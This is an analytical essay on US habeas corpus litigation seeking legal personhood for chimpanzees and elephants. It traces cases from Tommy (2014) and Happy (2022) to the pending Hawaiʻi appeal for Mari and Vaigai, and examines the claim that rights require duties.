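# Why courts deny legal personhood to sentient animals and grant it to corporations

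## Legal persons, sentient animals and the writ of habeas corpus

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to have rights, duties or both in its own name. Human beings and corporations are legal persons, but in the United States animals are not. Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit, has asked courts in several states to recognise particular chimpanzees and elephants as persons for the sole purpose of release from captivity. No court has granted a petition. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard argument in the latest case, for two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, on 9 November 2026 (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*).

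The New York legislature created the Wildlife Conservation Society, the corporation that runs the Bronx Zoo, by statute in 1895. Its charter makes it "a body corporate and politic" that may buy and hold land and goods, borrow against its property, and buy, sell or exchange animals. For nearly fifty years it kept Happy, an Asian elephant, who could own nothing and could not sue. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, itself a corporation, went to court on her behalf to have her moved to a sanctuary. The society defended the suit in its own name, filed sworn statements and won. New York's highest court held in 2022 that Happy was not a person whom habeas corpus protects. She died at the zoo in May 2026, aged 55. In its announcement, *At 55 years old, Happy was euthanized following hospice care* (2026), the society called the litigation "frivolous".

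Lawyers still divide persons into natural and artificial, as William Blackstone did in the 1760s in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, which American judges consult on the old, judge-made common law. Blackstone wrote that natural persons are "such as the God of nature formed us", meaning human beings, while artificial persons, such as corporations, are "created and devised by human laws for the purposes of society and government". Ackerman (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, relied on this division when the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees. Animals fit neither description, and Blackstone dealt with them under property. An owner's title to a captured wild animal was only "qualified", however, and lapsed if the animal regained its natural liberty.

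Later theorists dropped the theology. John Salmond's textbook *Jurisprudence* defines a person as any being whom the law regards as capable of rights or duties. John Chipman Gray's *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909) defines a person as a subject of legal rights and duties. Neither definition mentions human beings or minds. The difference between "or" and "and" matters because whether a being can hold rights without bearing duties became one of the most contested points in the animal cases.

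Legislatures define "person" by listing what it includes. The general definition in Colorado's statutes covers individuals, corporations, governments and their agencies, estates, trusts, partnerships, associations and any "other legal entity", unless the context requires otherwise. But in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court read the same word in the state's statute on unlawful detention to mean only human beings. The class of legal persons can therefore be wider in contract law than in challenges to detention.

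### Sentience, moral importance and legal status

Discussions of these cases often confuse three separate questions. The first is whether a being is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad, which biologists and philosophers of mind study. The second is whether it matters morally, which is a question of ethics. The third is whether it is a legal person, which depends on what legislatures and courts have decided. A lawyer can answer the third question without taking a view on the other two.

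The opinion in Happy's case, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), treated sentience and legal personhood as separate matters. Writing for the majority, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore accepted that animals are "unquestionably" sentient and that New York law in many contexts obliges people to treat them with dignity and respect, but held that they are not persons with a right to liberty. These positions are consistent. Conversely, the society that runs the zoo is a legal person, though nobody supposes that it has experiences.

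Anyone who thinks sentience should settle the legal question therefore needs an argument for the connection. Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent offered one, starting from Jeremy Bentham's remark that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. But Wilson thought the word "person" was a distraction, and he did not claim that the capacity to suffer makes an elephant a person. He wrote that Happy is an elephant, and that the proper question was whether the law should grant her certain rights, given what people now know about elephants. The majority and the dissent largely agreed about elephants' minds but disagreed about the legal consequences.

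### How habeas corpus works

Habeas corpus is a court order requiring whoever holds a person in custody to justify the detention or end it. The name, Latin for roughly "that you have the body", comes from the order's traditional instruction to the jailer to bring the prisoner before a judge. A writ is a formal written order, and lawyers call this one the Great Writ. It was in use in England by the thirteenth century.

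The procedure begins with a petition. Colorado's statute requires a sworn written document that sets out the facts of the imprisonment, explains why it is illegal and names the captor. A judge may reject the petition at once if it shows no entitlement to relief. Otherwise, as Ackerman explains of the Michigan rules, the judge must promptly issue either the writ or an order to show cause. The writ commands the captor to produce the prisoner, while an order to show cause requires the captor to give reasons for the imprisonment. The order is more practical when the prisoner is a very large animal.

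The captor then answers by citing legal authority for the detention, such as a court's sentence or a custody order, and the judge decides whether that authority is valid. The petitioner has to show that the confinement is illegal. If the captor's answer fails, the judge orders release, but this doesn't always mean setting the prisoner free. Michigan's statute lets the judge commit the prisoner to the custody of a suitable individual, which is useful when the prisoner is a child. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked for Happy to be transferred to a sanctuary. DiFiore counted that request against the petition, because New York courts generally grant the writ only when the prisoner would be entitled to immediate release.

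Happy's case got part of the way through this sequence. *Brief of Amici Curiae Habeas Corpus Experts for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Whitson, Johnson, Byrialsen and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers and scholars who supported the petition, gives the dates. The Nonhuman Rights Project filed in rural Orleans County on 2 October 2018. A judge there issued an order to show cause on 16 November, held a hearing on 14 December and then sent the case to the Bronx, where another judge dismissed it on 18 February 2020. No court made findings on whether Happy's conditions were bad or whether a sanctuary would be better. The Michigan chimpanzees' case did not get as far, because the trial judge refused their petition without a hearing. In Hawaiʻi, the immediate demand is for a hearing at which the evidence can be admitted, the step missing from these earlier cases.

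Animal advocates chose the writ partly because it reaches private captors as well as the state. New York's courts describe it as a remedy against restraint "by state or citizen", and Michigan's statute covers detention "under any pretense whatsoever", including in child custody disputes. The writ can therefore be used against a privately run zoo as well as a prison, but only if the captive is a legal person.

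Someone else may file a habeas corpus petition on a prisoner's behalf, which is indispensable for a small child or anyone whose captor withholds pen and paper. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 1910 that any person may apply on behalf of any person. Courts differ on how close the helper's relationship to the prisoner must be. In Colorado, the trial judge ruled that the Nonhuman Rights Project could not act as the elephants' "next friend", the usual term for such a helper, because it had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for them. In Michigan, Ackerman concluded that the organization "plainly qualifies", because the rule there lets "another person" sue on the prisoner's behalf and the word "person" in Michigan statutes can include corporations. The corporation that brought the suit therefore counted as a person under the court rule, although the chimpanzees did not.

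### What the experts attested

These opinions contain little dispute about animal cognition. In Happy's case, several specialists swore that elephants are self-aware, have long-term memories, communicate intentionally, learn, solve problems and show empathy and strong emotional responses. DiFiore called all this "essentially undisputed".

The Colorado petition, for five African elephants, was more detailed and included affidavits from seven biologists. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's summary, elephants have the largest brains of any land animal in absolute terms, with nearly as many cortical neurons as humans. They use as many as forty-seven types of call and more than three hundred gestures, signals and postures. They are aware of death, accumulate social knowledge as they age, and walk tens of kilometres a day in the wild. One affidavit added that without exercise, variety and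 company they suffer chronic frustration, boredom and stress, which lead in time to physical disability and often to brain damage. Whitson and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, described grief and compassion as part of a whole life for these animals, and wrote about the lifelong bonds among females in a herd.

The early New York petitions concerned the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko. According to Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, primatologists in those cases described similarities between chimpanzees and human beings in brain development, communication, autonomy and sentience. Fahey, now retired, was a judge of New York's highest court when Tommy's case came before it, and he filed the brief to support the petition in Hawaiʻi.

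Some of the evidence on self-awareness comes from Happy herself. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal investigates the mark. Happy's behaviour suggested that she recognised herself, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Happy, an Asian Elephant Who Demonstrated That Her Species Might Be Self-Aware*. The article lists magpies, beluga whales and a fish, the cleaner wrasse, among the other animals that have passed. The wrasse's result is a reason either to be cautious about the test or to think that fish may be more self-aware than is usually assumed.

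In some places, the courts' acceptance of the evidence amounts to less than a finding of fact. The Colorado zoo "vigorously disputed" the petition's factual claims, above all any suggestion of poor care. The trial judge took the claims as true, as a judge must when ruling on a motion to dismiss. Fahey calls the evidence on elephants "unrebutted", which is fair, but these cases ended before a zoo would have had to rebut it. The New York experts wrote about elephants in general and did not comment on Happy's own circumstances. Her zoo's chief veterinarian did, and swore that Happy was healthy, well adapted to her surroundings and likely to suffer from a move. Nobody seriously contested the account of what kind of mind an elephant has, but whether these particular elephants were badly off remained in dispute.

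### Autonomy and sentience

The petitions rest mainly on autonomy rather than sentience. The experts in Happy's case called elephants autonomous because they direct their behaviour by "some non-observable, internal cognitive process" and do not simply respond by reflex. This definition does not require feeling. A newborn baby can be in pain or at ease long before it directs much of its own behaviour, so a being can be sentient with very little autonomy.

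Basing the claim on autonomy suits habeas corpus. A court can reply to a complaint about an animal's suffering by saying that the keeper should treat it better, but better treatment does not resolve the complaint that the animal cannot decide where to go and with whom. The petitions for Tommy and Kiko accordingly alleged no cruelty and asked for no improvement in welfare. As Fahey recounts, they challenged the detention itself rather than its conditions.

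In practice, advocates argue from both autonomy and harm. *Elephant Cognition Experts Make the Case for Mari and Vaigai's Liberty* (Fern, 2026) describes a brief that four elephant specialists filed in the Hawaiʻi case. In the brief, autonomy means making decisions about movement, relationships and daily life. But much of the brief concerns harm, such as chronic stress that damages the brain, and rocking and swaying that zoo visitors mistake for dancing. A zoo that managed to keep its elephants content would answer the argument about harm but not the one about autonomy.

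Autonomy is also hard to rely on in court because nobody has said how much of it is needed. Judge Jenny Rivera, who dissented alongside Wilson, argued that liberty rights come from autonomy. DiFiore objected that Rivera had not defined the term and that it could apply to a vast number of species.

### What the law already forbids

Animals can have legal protection without being legal persons. New York's statutes make it an offence to torture, neglect or abandon an animal, to kill one without justification or to stage animal fights. Veterinarians there must report suspected cruelty. An owner can set up a trust for a pet's care, and a judge in a divorce may consider a companion animal's best interests in deciding who keeps it. The state also largely bans the ivory trade and has barred elephants from entertainment acts, except those of accredited zoos and wildlife sanctuaries. The federal Animal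 Welfare Act regulates the treatment of animals in research, transport, exhibition and sale, and the federal Endangered Species Act protects wildlife. DiFiore cited these laws as proof that animals are not the equivalent of "things".

These statutes impose duties on human beings and allow zoos to keep elephants. The Nonhuman Rights Project did not dispute that the Bronx Zoo complied with all of them. In Colorado, the trial judge took the petition's claims as true and accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but dismissed the case because the law permitted their zoo to hold them for public display as it did.

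## The habeas corpus cases for chimpanzees and elephants, 2013 to 2026

The Nonhuman Rights Project filed its first petitions in December 2013, for four chimpanzees in three New York counties. By October 2026 appellate courts in six states had ruled on its petitions, and all had ruled against the group. The table lists the main decisions. In New York, the "Supreme Court" is a trial court, appeals go to one of four regional departments of the Appellate Division, and the highest court is the Court of Appeals.

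| Animals | Court and vote, where known | Date | Main ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy, a chimpanzee | New York Appellate Division, Third Department (5–0) | December 2014 | Not a person, because unable to bear duties |
| Kiko, a chimpanzee | New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department | 2015 | Petition sought a transfer instead of release |
| Hercules and Leo, chimpanzees | New York trial court (one judge) | July 2015 | Tommy's case was binding |
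| Tommy and Kiko, second petitions | New York Appellate Division, First Department | 2017 | "Person" means a human being |
| Beulah, Minnie and Karen, elephants | Connecticut Appellate Court | 2019 | Writ never meant for animals |
| Happy, an elephant | New York Court of Appeals (5–2) | 2022 | Writ protects the liberty of humans |
| Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, elephants | Colorado Supreme Court (6–0) | January 2025 | "Person" in the statute means a human being |
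| Seven chimpanzees | Michigan Court of Appeals | October 2025 | Animals are property at common law |
| Mari and Vaigai, elephants | Hawaiʻi Intermediate Court of Appeals (3–0) | January 2026 | Writ covers only persons; further appeal pending |
| Elephants in Pennsylvania | Pennsylvania Superior Court | October 2026 | Elephants are chattels |

### The first chimpanzee cases

Tommy, a chimpanzee, lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko, another chimpanzee, lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Stony Brook University held Hercules and Leo, two young adult males, and had used them since 2010 to study how primates move. The Nonhuman Rights Project filed habeas corpus petitions for the four after learning that three of the seven chimpanzees known to be in captivity in New York had recently died. Three trial judges refused the petitions without first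 hearing from the animals' keepers.

Tommy's appeal produced the decision that shaped most of the later litigation. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, decided on 4 December 2014, a unanimous panel of five held that a chimpanzee is not a "person" protected by habeas corpus, chiefly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties (Peters, 2014). New York's habeas corpus statute does not define "person", so Peters looked to the common law and found no precedent for treating an animal as one. Peters did not treat that as decisive, since judges have widened the writ before. While the appeal was pending, the panel had barred Tommy's owners from moving him to Florida.

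The other two appeals did not resolve whether chimpanzees can be legal persons. In Kiko's case, the Fourth Department ruled against him because the Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move him to a suitable facility and had not asked for his immediate release. The Second Department dismissed the appeal for Hercules and Leo on procedural grounds. In 2015, the Court of Appeals declined to hear either Tommy's case or Kiko's.

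Under the traditional rule, losing one habeas corpus petition does not bar another. The Nonhuman Rights Project therefore filed again for Hercules and Leo, this time in Manhattan, where Justice Barbara Jaffe signed an order requiring the university to justify the detention. She did not issue a writ or find that the chimpanzees were persons. Jaffe explained in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Stanley* (2015) that earlier judges had ruled without hearing both sides, and that she thought the question important enough to hear them.

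The university's lawyers argued that the organisation had no standing, that it had sued in the wrong county and that the earlier refusal had settled the matter. Jaffe rejected all three arguments. She also rejected the warning that a ruling for two chimpanzees would lead to many cases for zoo animals, farm animals and pets, because New York's courts do not deny a good claim on the ground that many others are likely to follow. But a New York trial judge has to follow an Appellate Division ruling from another region unless a higher court or her own region's Appellate Division has decided otherwise. Neither had, so Jaffe had to follow the ruling in Tommy's case. She wrote of the effort to win rights for chimpanzees that "some day they may even succeed", and dismissed the petition on 29 July 2015.

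The organisation also filed second petitions for Tommy and Kiko. The First Department rejected them in 2017, partly because it read the word "person" in the habeas corpus statute as limiting the writ to human beings. Peters, writing for another department of the same court, had also denied the writ to a chimpanzee, but had read the statute as leaving the writ's reach to the common law.

The Court of Appeals refused in 2018 to hear that case too. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the refusal but wrote a separate opinion, the first by an American appellate judge to take the organisation's argument seriously. In his 2026 brief for the Hawaiʻi elephants, Fahey explains that his opinion rested on the principles that legal personhood is not the same as being human, that a right to liberty does not necessarily depend on the capacity to bear duties, and that courts should look to the nature of the being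 that seeks relief, above all its autonomy. He later voted to hear Happy's case, but he reached the compulsory retirement age of 70 and left the court at the end of 2021, before the case was argued.

### The elephant cases from Connecticut to Pennsylvania

In 2019, Connecticut's Appellate Court rejected a habeas corpus petition from the Nonhuman Rights Project for Beulah, Minnie and Karen, three elephants at the Commerford Zoo. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's summary, the judges found no sign that habeas corpus was ever intended for an animal, however autonomous, and added that elephants cannot bear duties. They also wrote that ruling for the elephants would oblige them to "upend this state's legal system". The organisation lost again in the same court in 2020. A Massachusetts appeals court rejected a similar case against the city of New Bedford that year.

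Happy's case was the first of these to be argued in a state's highest court. Other elephants at the Bronx Zoo had injured her first companion so badly that the zoo put the animal down in 2002, and a later companion fell ill and was also put down. The zoo then announced that it would acquire no more elephants. By 2022 only Happy and another female, Patty, were left. The zoo kept them in adjoining enclosures because they were hostile to each other, though they could still hear, smell and touch each other. The Nonhuman Rights Project complained that Happy had too little contact with other elephants. The zoo's director replied that she had never got on well with them, and the proposed sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants in captivity may quarrel. The organisation thought she might still form good relationships there.

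The Court of Appeals ruled against Happy five to two. DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, so the ruling did not depend on the details of Happy's life. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented at length. Happy stayed at the zoo until her death.

Colorado's Supreme Court based its decision on a statute, ruling 6–0 against the organisation on 21 January 2025, with Justice Hood not taking part. Justice Maria Berkenkotter treated the right to habeas corpus in Colorado as defined by the legislature, which had written "any person". She thought legislators would have been explicit if they had meant to make a change as large as letting animals sue. The court added that it would have reached the same result under the common law, where the organisation relied mainly on Fahey's opinion and the two dissents in Happy's case. Those three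 opinions were most of the judicial support the organisation could cite, and none had won a majority.

In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected the petition for the seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to review that decision on 17 July 2026, with Justice Elizabeth Welch dissenting. The organisation asked the court to reconsider in August. On 5 October 2026 the Pennsylvania Superior Court ruled against a group of elephants and called them chattels, the common law's word for movable property.

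### Mari and Vaigai

The Hawaiʻi case concerns two wild-born Asian elephants, Mari, 51, and Vaigai, 41. The ABA Journal's *Hawaii Supreme Court will hear case seeking freedom for elephants* reported that Mari came to the Honolulu Zoo in 1982 and Vaigai ten years later. Their enclosure covers 1.5 acres. Angarone reported that the Nonhuman Rights Project compares this with the 6,400 acres they could roam in the wild, and that its lawyer told the court the dirt floor is hard on their joints and they cannot bathe.

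The organisation filed in 2023, and a trial judge dismissed the petition the following year. The state's Intermediate Court of Appeals affirmed the dismissal on 28 January 2026. *Summary Disposition Order* (Hiraoka, 2026) gives the court's three reasons. First, the habeas corpus statute uses "person" in its ordinary sense, which does not include elephants. Second, the statute replaces the common-law writ, so the organisation cannot rely on that writ instead. Third, even if the common-law writ were available, it covered only persons.

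On the first step, Hiraoka cited a 1980 Hawaiʻi decision about a man prosecuted for stealing a dolphin. The defendant invoked the "choice of evils" defence, which can excuse a crime committed to spare oneself or "any other person" a greater harm, and the court held that a dolphin was not another person. The case concerned a defence to a criminal charge, so it is weak evidence about who may use habeas corpus, but it does show that Hawaiʻi's judges had already declined once to count an intelligent animal as a "person".

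The other two judges on the panel, Clyde Wadsworth and Kimberly Guidry, agreed with the result but wrote separately on the elephants' claim. They did not dispute that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care. They expressed some sympathy for "the plight of Mari and Vaigai", but they thought the legislature had left them no choice.

On 10 June 2026 the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal. Its *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) gives no reasons, so it is hard to infer more than an interest in the question. The panel consisted of four justices and a trial judge filling a vacancy. Hawaiʻi became the third state whose highest court agreed to hear one of these elephant cases (Nonhuman Rights Project, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Case Seeking Liberty for Elephants*, 2026). The court heard the argument on 9 November at Punahou School in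 Honolulu, in front of about 500 high-school students. It had not ruled by 12 November, when Hawaiʻi Public Radio last updated Ladao's report, *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (2026).

### Asking for a transfer instead of release

Courts have also refused these petitions on grounds that do not at first seem to depend on whether an animal is a person. One is that the Nonhuman Rights Project has asked for the wrong remedy, a move to a sanctuary instead of release. The group accepted that Happy could not safely wander New York's streets or return to the wild.

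The court in Kiko's case relied on this objection alone, while other courts have used it as a supporting reason. The Colorado Supreme Court called it "yet another reason" to refuse relief, and Hiraoka quoted that passage in a footnote. The Hawaiʻi petition proposed a "rewilding" facility in Asia as one possible destination. That is closer to release than an American sanctuary, but Hiraoka still considered it another form of confinement.

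DiFiore reasoned that if the most a court could do for Happy was move her from one lawful confinement to another, then the Nonhuman Rights Project had implicitly conceded in its request that Happy had no right to liberty.

Wilson replied that judges have long used the writ to move people, particularly children, from one custodian to another. A judge who took a child from an abusive father sent the child to live with someone else rather than releasing the child to live alone. In one case Wilson relied on, the court gave custody of a daughter to another person even though her father was presumed to have the right to keep her.

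Jaffe also cited New York cases involving adults. A 1981 decision allowed a wife to use habeas corpus to have her incapacitated husband returned to her from his daughter's custody. In 1995, an appellate court observed that the Court of Appeals had tacitly approved using the writ to move a mentally ill person to a different institution. Jaffe therefore did not consider herself bound by the decision in Kiko's case.

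New York's precedents better support Wilson's argument. DiFiore at one point stated, without exceptions, that the writ requires a right to immediate release, but the decision she cited says only that it "generally" does. The exceptions that Wilson and Jaffe cited involve people who, like Happy, could not look after themselves if a judge released them. A toddler's need for a guardian does not rule out a right to liberty, and the same reasoning applies to the request to send Happy to a sanctuary. DiFiore's conclusion therefore has to rest on her separate holding that the writ is for humans.

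The objection still matters in practice. Few animals that have spent decades in a zoo could survive alone, so a court that insisted on full release could reject a petition for almost any captive elephant, even if it was willing to call the elephant a person. The objection would also allow the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to rule against Mari and Vaigai without deciding what a person is.

### Confinement that broke no law

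The other ground is that the keepers were acting legally. The Nonhuman Rights Project has repeatedly declined to allege that a keeper broke any animal welfare law. Its lawyer told the judges in Tommy's case that his owners complied with state and federal statutes and that the problem was the statutes. But the organisation did not challenge any of those statutes, as Peters noted. It took the same position for Hercules and Leo, saying that their living conditions were irrelevant and that the only issue was whether anyone could lawfully detain them.

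This concession kept the argument on detention itself but gave judges an easy way to dismiss the case. The Colorado trial judge used it, holding that even if the elephants were entitled to sue, a "broad framework of laws" let the zoo keep them on display.

Compliance with the Animal Welfare Act is a good answer to a habeas petition only if the captive is the sort of being that the Act allows people to keep. Holding an innocent adult human requires legal authority, even if no statute on zoos forbids it. To that extent, the argument from compliance assumes that animals have no right to liberty, which is what the petitions dispute. The argument is stronger if the statutes positively authorise zoos to hold elephants, as the Colorado judge thought. The law can also authorise the detention of persons, such as convicted prisoners, so the organisation would then have to show that an elephant's right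 to liberty overrides the statute.

Wilson argued from history that complying with the statutes had never been enough to defeat a habeas petition. English and American judges used habeas corpus to free enslaved people while the law still allowed others to own them. He began his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited behind bars in its monkey house in 1906 until protests by African American ministers forced his release. Wilson wrote that Benga and Happy had both suffered greatly from confinement that violated no statute and did society little or no good.

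Benga's example supports Wilson's point that a confinement can be unjust without breaking a statute. It is weaker support for letting an elephant use the writ because, as Wilson acknowledged, Benga was human. DiFiore called it "odious" to compare elephants to the enslaved people, women and children whom earlier courts had freed.

Wilson proposed that judges weigh the value of the confinement to the captor and society against the value of release to the animal, instead of testing the confinement's legality. DiFiore objected that this would have a judge decide where an animal would be better off, when the question in habeas corpus is whether the detention is lawful. She expected a "morass" of case-by-case inquiries with no agreed standard.

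Wilson's test also differed somewhat from what the Nonhuman Rights Project had asked for. He treated the severity of Happy's conditions as a question of fact that might decide her case, whereas the organisation had told Jaffe that conditions did not matter. The Hawaiʻi petition comes closer to his approach because it alleges physical and psychological harm as well as lost autonomy.

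## The argument that rights require duties

When a New York appeals court refused Tommy's petition in 2014, it relied on the duty requirement: the view that only what can bear legal duties can be a legal person or hold rights such as liberty. The reasoning of the presiding judge, Peters, comes to this:

1. A legal person is a subject of both rights and duties.
2. Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.
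3. Chimpanzees are therefore not legal persons.
4. Only a legal person can have the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects.
5. Tommy therefore has no such right.

Peters relied mainly on reference works for the first premise. *Black's Law Dictionary*, which American courts often cite, defined a "person" as either a human being or an entity, such as a corporation, that the law recognises as having "the rights and duties" of a human being. It quoted Salmond's *Jurisprudence* in support. Peters added Gray's definition and several state cases, and noted that corporations also bear duties. For the broader claim that rights and responsibilities go together, Peters cited two articles by Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University who opposes legal personhood for animals. Peters cited nothing for the second premise, which the opinion introduces with the words "Needless to say".

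### "And" or "or"

The dictionary's seventh edition misquoted Salmond as defining a person by the capacity for "rights and duties". The 1947 edition of *Jurisprudence*, which the dictionary cited, reads "rights or duties". Spencer Lo, a lawyer working with the Nonhuman Rights Project, obtained the original passage from the Library of Congress, and Elizabeth Stein (2017) submitted the page to a court on the organisation's behalf in *Notice of Motion for Leave to File Response of Editor-in-Chief*. Under the original wording, a being with rights and no duties is a person, so the third step of the argument no longer follows from the first two.

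On 6 April 2017 the organisation wrote to Bryan Garner, the dictionary's editor-in-chief, who replied the same day: "I've marked it for correction in the 11th edition." Stein then asked the court hearing the second petitions for Tommy and Kiko to consider the exchange. The court refused, according to the organisation's notes on the opinion. The eleventh edition, published in 2019, replaced "and" with "or", as Lo reported for the organisation in *What Is A Legal Person*.

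Lo overstates the misquotation's importance by calling it "a fundamental error at the heart of the court's decision". The dictionary's own definition also had "rights and duties", and Lo reports a change only to the quotation. Peters accurately quoted Gray's statement that a person is a subject of "legal rights and duties", but left out Gray's more important statement, on a page that Stein cites, that someone with rights but no duties, or duties but no rights, is a person. Stein points out that most of the state cases had taken their definition from the same dictionary, so they add little independent support.

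Legal writers are inconsistent about whether persons have rights "and" duties or rights "or" duties. Salmond writes "rights or duties", then two sentences later describes persons as the substances of which "rights and duties are the attributes". *Personhood, Animals, and the Law*, a 2013 article, calls a legal person essentially the subject of "rights and obligations". *Legal Personhood*, published by Cambridge University Press, uses "rights and/or duties" and adds that the capacity to hold rights may be enough. It would be unwise to rely on the choice of conjunction in textbooks to decide whether a chimpanzee can leave a cage.

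Salmond's *Jurisprudence* supports the result in Tommy's case but not Peters's reasoning. In the next section, Salmond writes that "Beasts are not persons" and calls them "merely things". He thought animals had no legal rights because the law did not recognise their interests, and he treated their lack of duties as a separate matter.

A more basic difficulty is that any such definition describes the outcome of decisions like this one, so a judge can't use it to make them. Salmond's person is a being whom the law *regards* as capable of rights or duties. If the court had given Tommy a right to liberty, the law would have regarded him as capable of a right, and he would have met the definition. Peters even quoted a Pennsylvania judge's similar remark that personhood arises "from the ascription of rights and duties to the subject".

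In Happy's case, New York's highest court used a weaker version of the duty requirement. DiFiore wrote that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to assume duties, citing the dictionary's eleventh edition, which has the corrected quotation. That is probably right, but lacking a capacity that persons often have can't by itself exclude an elephant. DiFiore's main ground for ruling against Happy was that habeas corpus belongs to humans.

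### Whether animals can bear duties

After losing Tommy's first appeal, the Nonhuman Rights Project also attacked the second premise. It filed about sixty pages of new affidavits from the primatologist Jane Goodall and five other specialists. According to the organisation's summary, they attested that chimpanzees knowingly take on obligations and honour them, keep promises, prefer fair exchanges and ostracise individuals who break social norms. The summary also describes chimpanzees as routinely entering into "contractual agreements", a term that overstates what they do.

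In *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Patrick C. Lavery* (2017), Webber held that the affidavits offered no new ground for a second petition. The organisation had also complained that Peters took "judicial notice" of chimpanzees' incapacity, meaning that the court accepted it as indisputable without evidence. Webber denied this. The complaint seems to me a fair description of Peters's sentence, which begins "Needless to say" and cites nothing, but it does not show that the sentence was false.

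Wilson, dissenting in Happy's case, doubted that anyone had explained what "bearing responsibilities" means. He wrote that dogs guard livestock, work for the police and detect cancers, and that the US Navy has trained dolphins and sea lions to protect sailors. Happy could have trampled her keepers and knew not to, while an estimated 70% of Americans have committed an offence for which they could be jailed.

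Cupp had already answered this kind of argument in *Letter-Brief of Amicus Curiae Richard L. Cupp Jr*, which opposed Tommy's second petition. He distinguishes a sense of responsibility from legal accountability. He suggests that even ants might have something like a sense of responsibility towards their colony. But when an adult chimpanzee at the Los Angeles Zoo beat a three-month-old chimpanzee to death in 2012, surely nobody thought of prosecuting the adult. Cupp also mentions a poster in the home office of Steven Wise, the organisation's president, joking that the organisation's lawyers may be the only ones whose clients are always innocent.

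Cupp has the stronger argument in this exchange. A police dog has a job but no legal duty, so if it refuses to search a car, it has broken no rule, though its handler may have. Wilson's figure about Americans also weakens his own case, because people can commit offences only if the law binds them.

Legal systems have sometimes punished animals. Salmond cites the rule in Exodus that an ox that kills someone must be stoned. A legislature could revive that rule, but it could not make the ox understand and follow it. Cupp's test is whether an animal has enough moral agency for people to *justly* hold it legally accountable. The affidavits about promises and fair exchange fall well short of showing that chimpanzees do. The second premise is therefore probably true, at least in this sense, so the argument depends on the connection between rights and duties.

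### Hohfeld's analysis of rights

Lawyers often say that rights and duties are "correlative". The standard account of this term comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor of the early twentieth century. *Hohfeld on Rights* (1919) uses the example of a landowner and someone who must keep off the land.

Suppose A owns a field and B lives next door. A has a claim-right that B stay out. This is the same legal fact as B's duty to A to stay out, described from A's side. It does not imply that A has any duty to B. If A promises B to mend the fence, A then has a duty to B, but that duty corresponds to a second claim-right, which B holds because of the promise. Without the promise, A owes B no repairs and B must still keep out. If A dies and a newborn inherits the field, B's duty continues, although the new owner cannot perform any duty.

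A claim-right therefore means that somebody else has a duty. If Happy had a claim-right not to be confined, the zoo would have a duty not to confine her, even though she cannot bear duties herself. Wilson used Hohfeld's example to make this point. In his view, the courts that followed Peters had confused "who can confer rights with who can hold rights". An elephant can hold rights that people give it, even though it cannot give rights to people.

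Hohfeld thought lawyers also used the word "right" for three other things. A privilege is the absence of a duty, so A may walk in the field if A has no duty to stay out. A power is the ability to change legal relations, as when A sells the field. An immunity is protection from somebody else's power. Wise (2017), in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, argues that bodily liberty is an immunity, like the right not to be enslaved. An immunity correlates with a "disability", or lack of power, in other people, so on Wise's account Peters was wrong to consider duties at all.

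Wise's classification of the right not to be locked in a cage as an immunity is doubtful. Locking a cage is a physical act that requires no legal power, so the right looks more like a claim-right against the keeper. A right that makes it legally impossible for anyone to own you is a clearer example of an immunity. But the objection to Peters does not depend on the classification, because neither kind of right requires its holder to have duties.

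The idea of a privilege poses more problems for Wilson's argument. He cites *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case about a hunted fox, in which the court referred to the "natural liberty" of wild animals. He takes this to contradict the majority's view that only humans have a natural right to liberty. But a fox can be free to run wherever it likes while anyone is free to catch it. Hohfeld illustrates the difference between a privilege and a right with a shrimp salad, whose owners tell X he may eat it if he can but do not agree not to interfere. X does no wrong by eating the salad, and the owners do him no wrong by holding on to the dish. Happy needed a right not to be confined by other people, which the fox's natural liberty does not include.

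### Duties to animals and duties about them

Wilson went further and argued that animals already have many legal rights. A federal statute forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles without a permit, so on his account the eagles have a correlative right. He said the same of the Endangered Species Act and of the cruelty laws that DiFiore had listed. He also quoted a federal appeals court that said in 2004 that animals "have many legal rights", but held that whales and dolphins could not sue under the Endangered Species Act.

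This argument works only if people owe the duty *to* the eagle. A law against defacing a monument imposes duties about the monument without giving it any rights. Salmond similarly held that hurting an animal might wrong its owner or society, but was "no wrong to the beast". Hohfeld's analysis pairs each duty with a right but does not settle who holds the right.

Philosophers of law have two main theories of what it means to have a right. According to the interest theory, A has a right when somebody else's duty serves an interest of A's, at least partly for A's own sake. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. For example, a landowner can enforce a neighbour's duty to keep out, or waive it by inviting the neighbour in.

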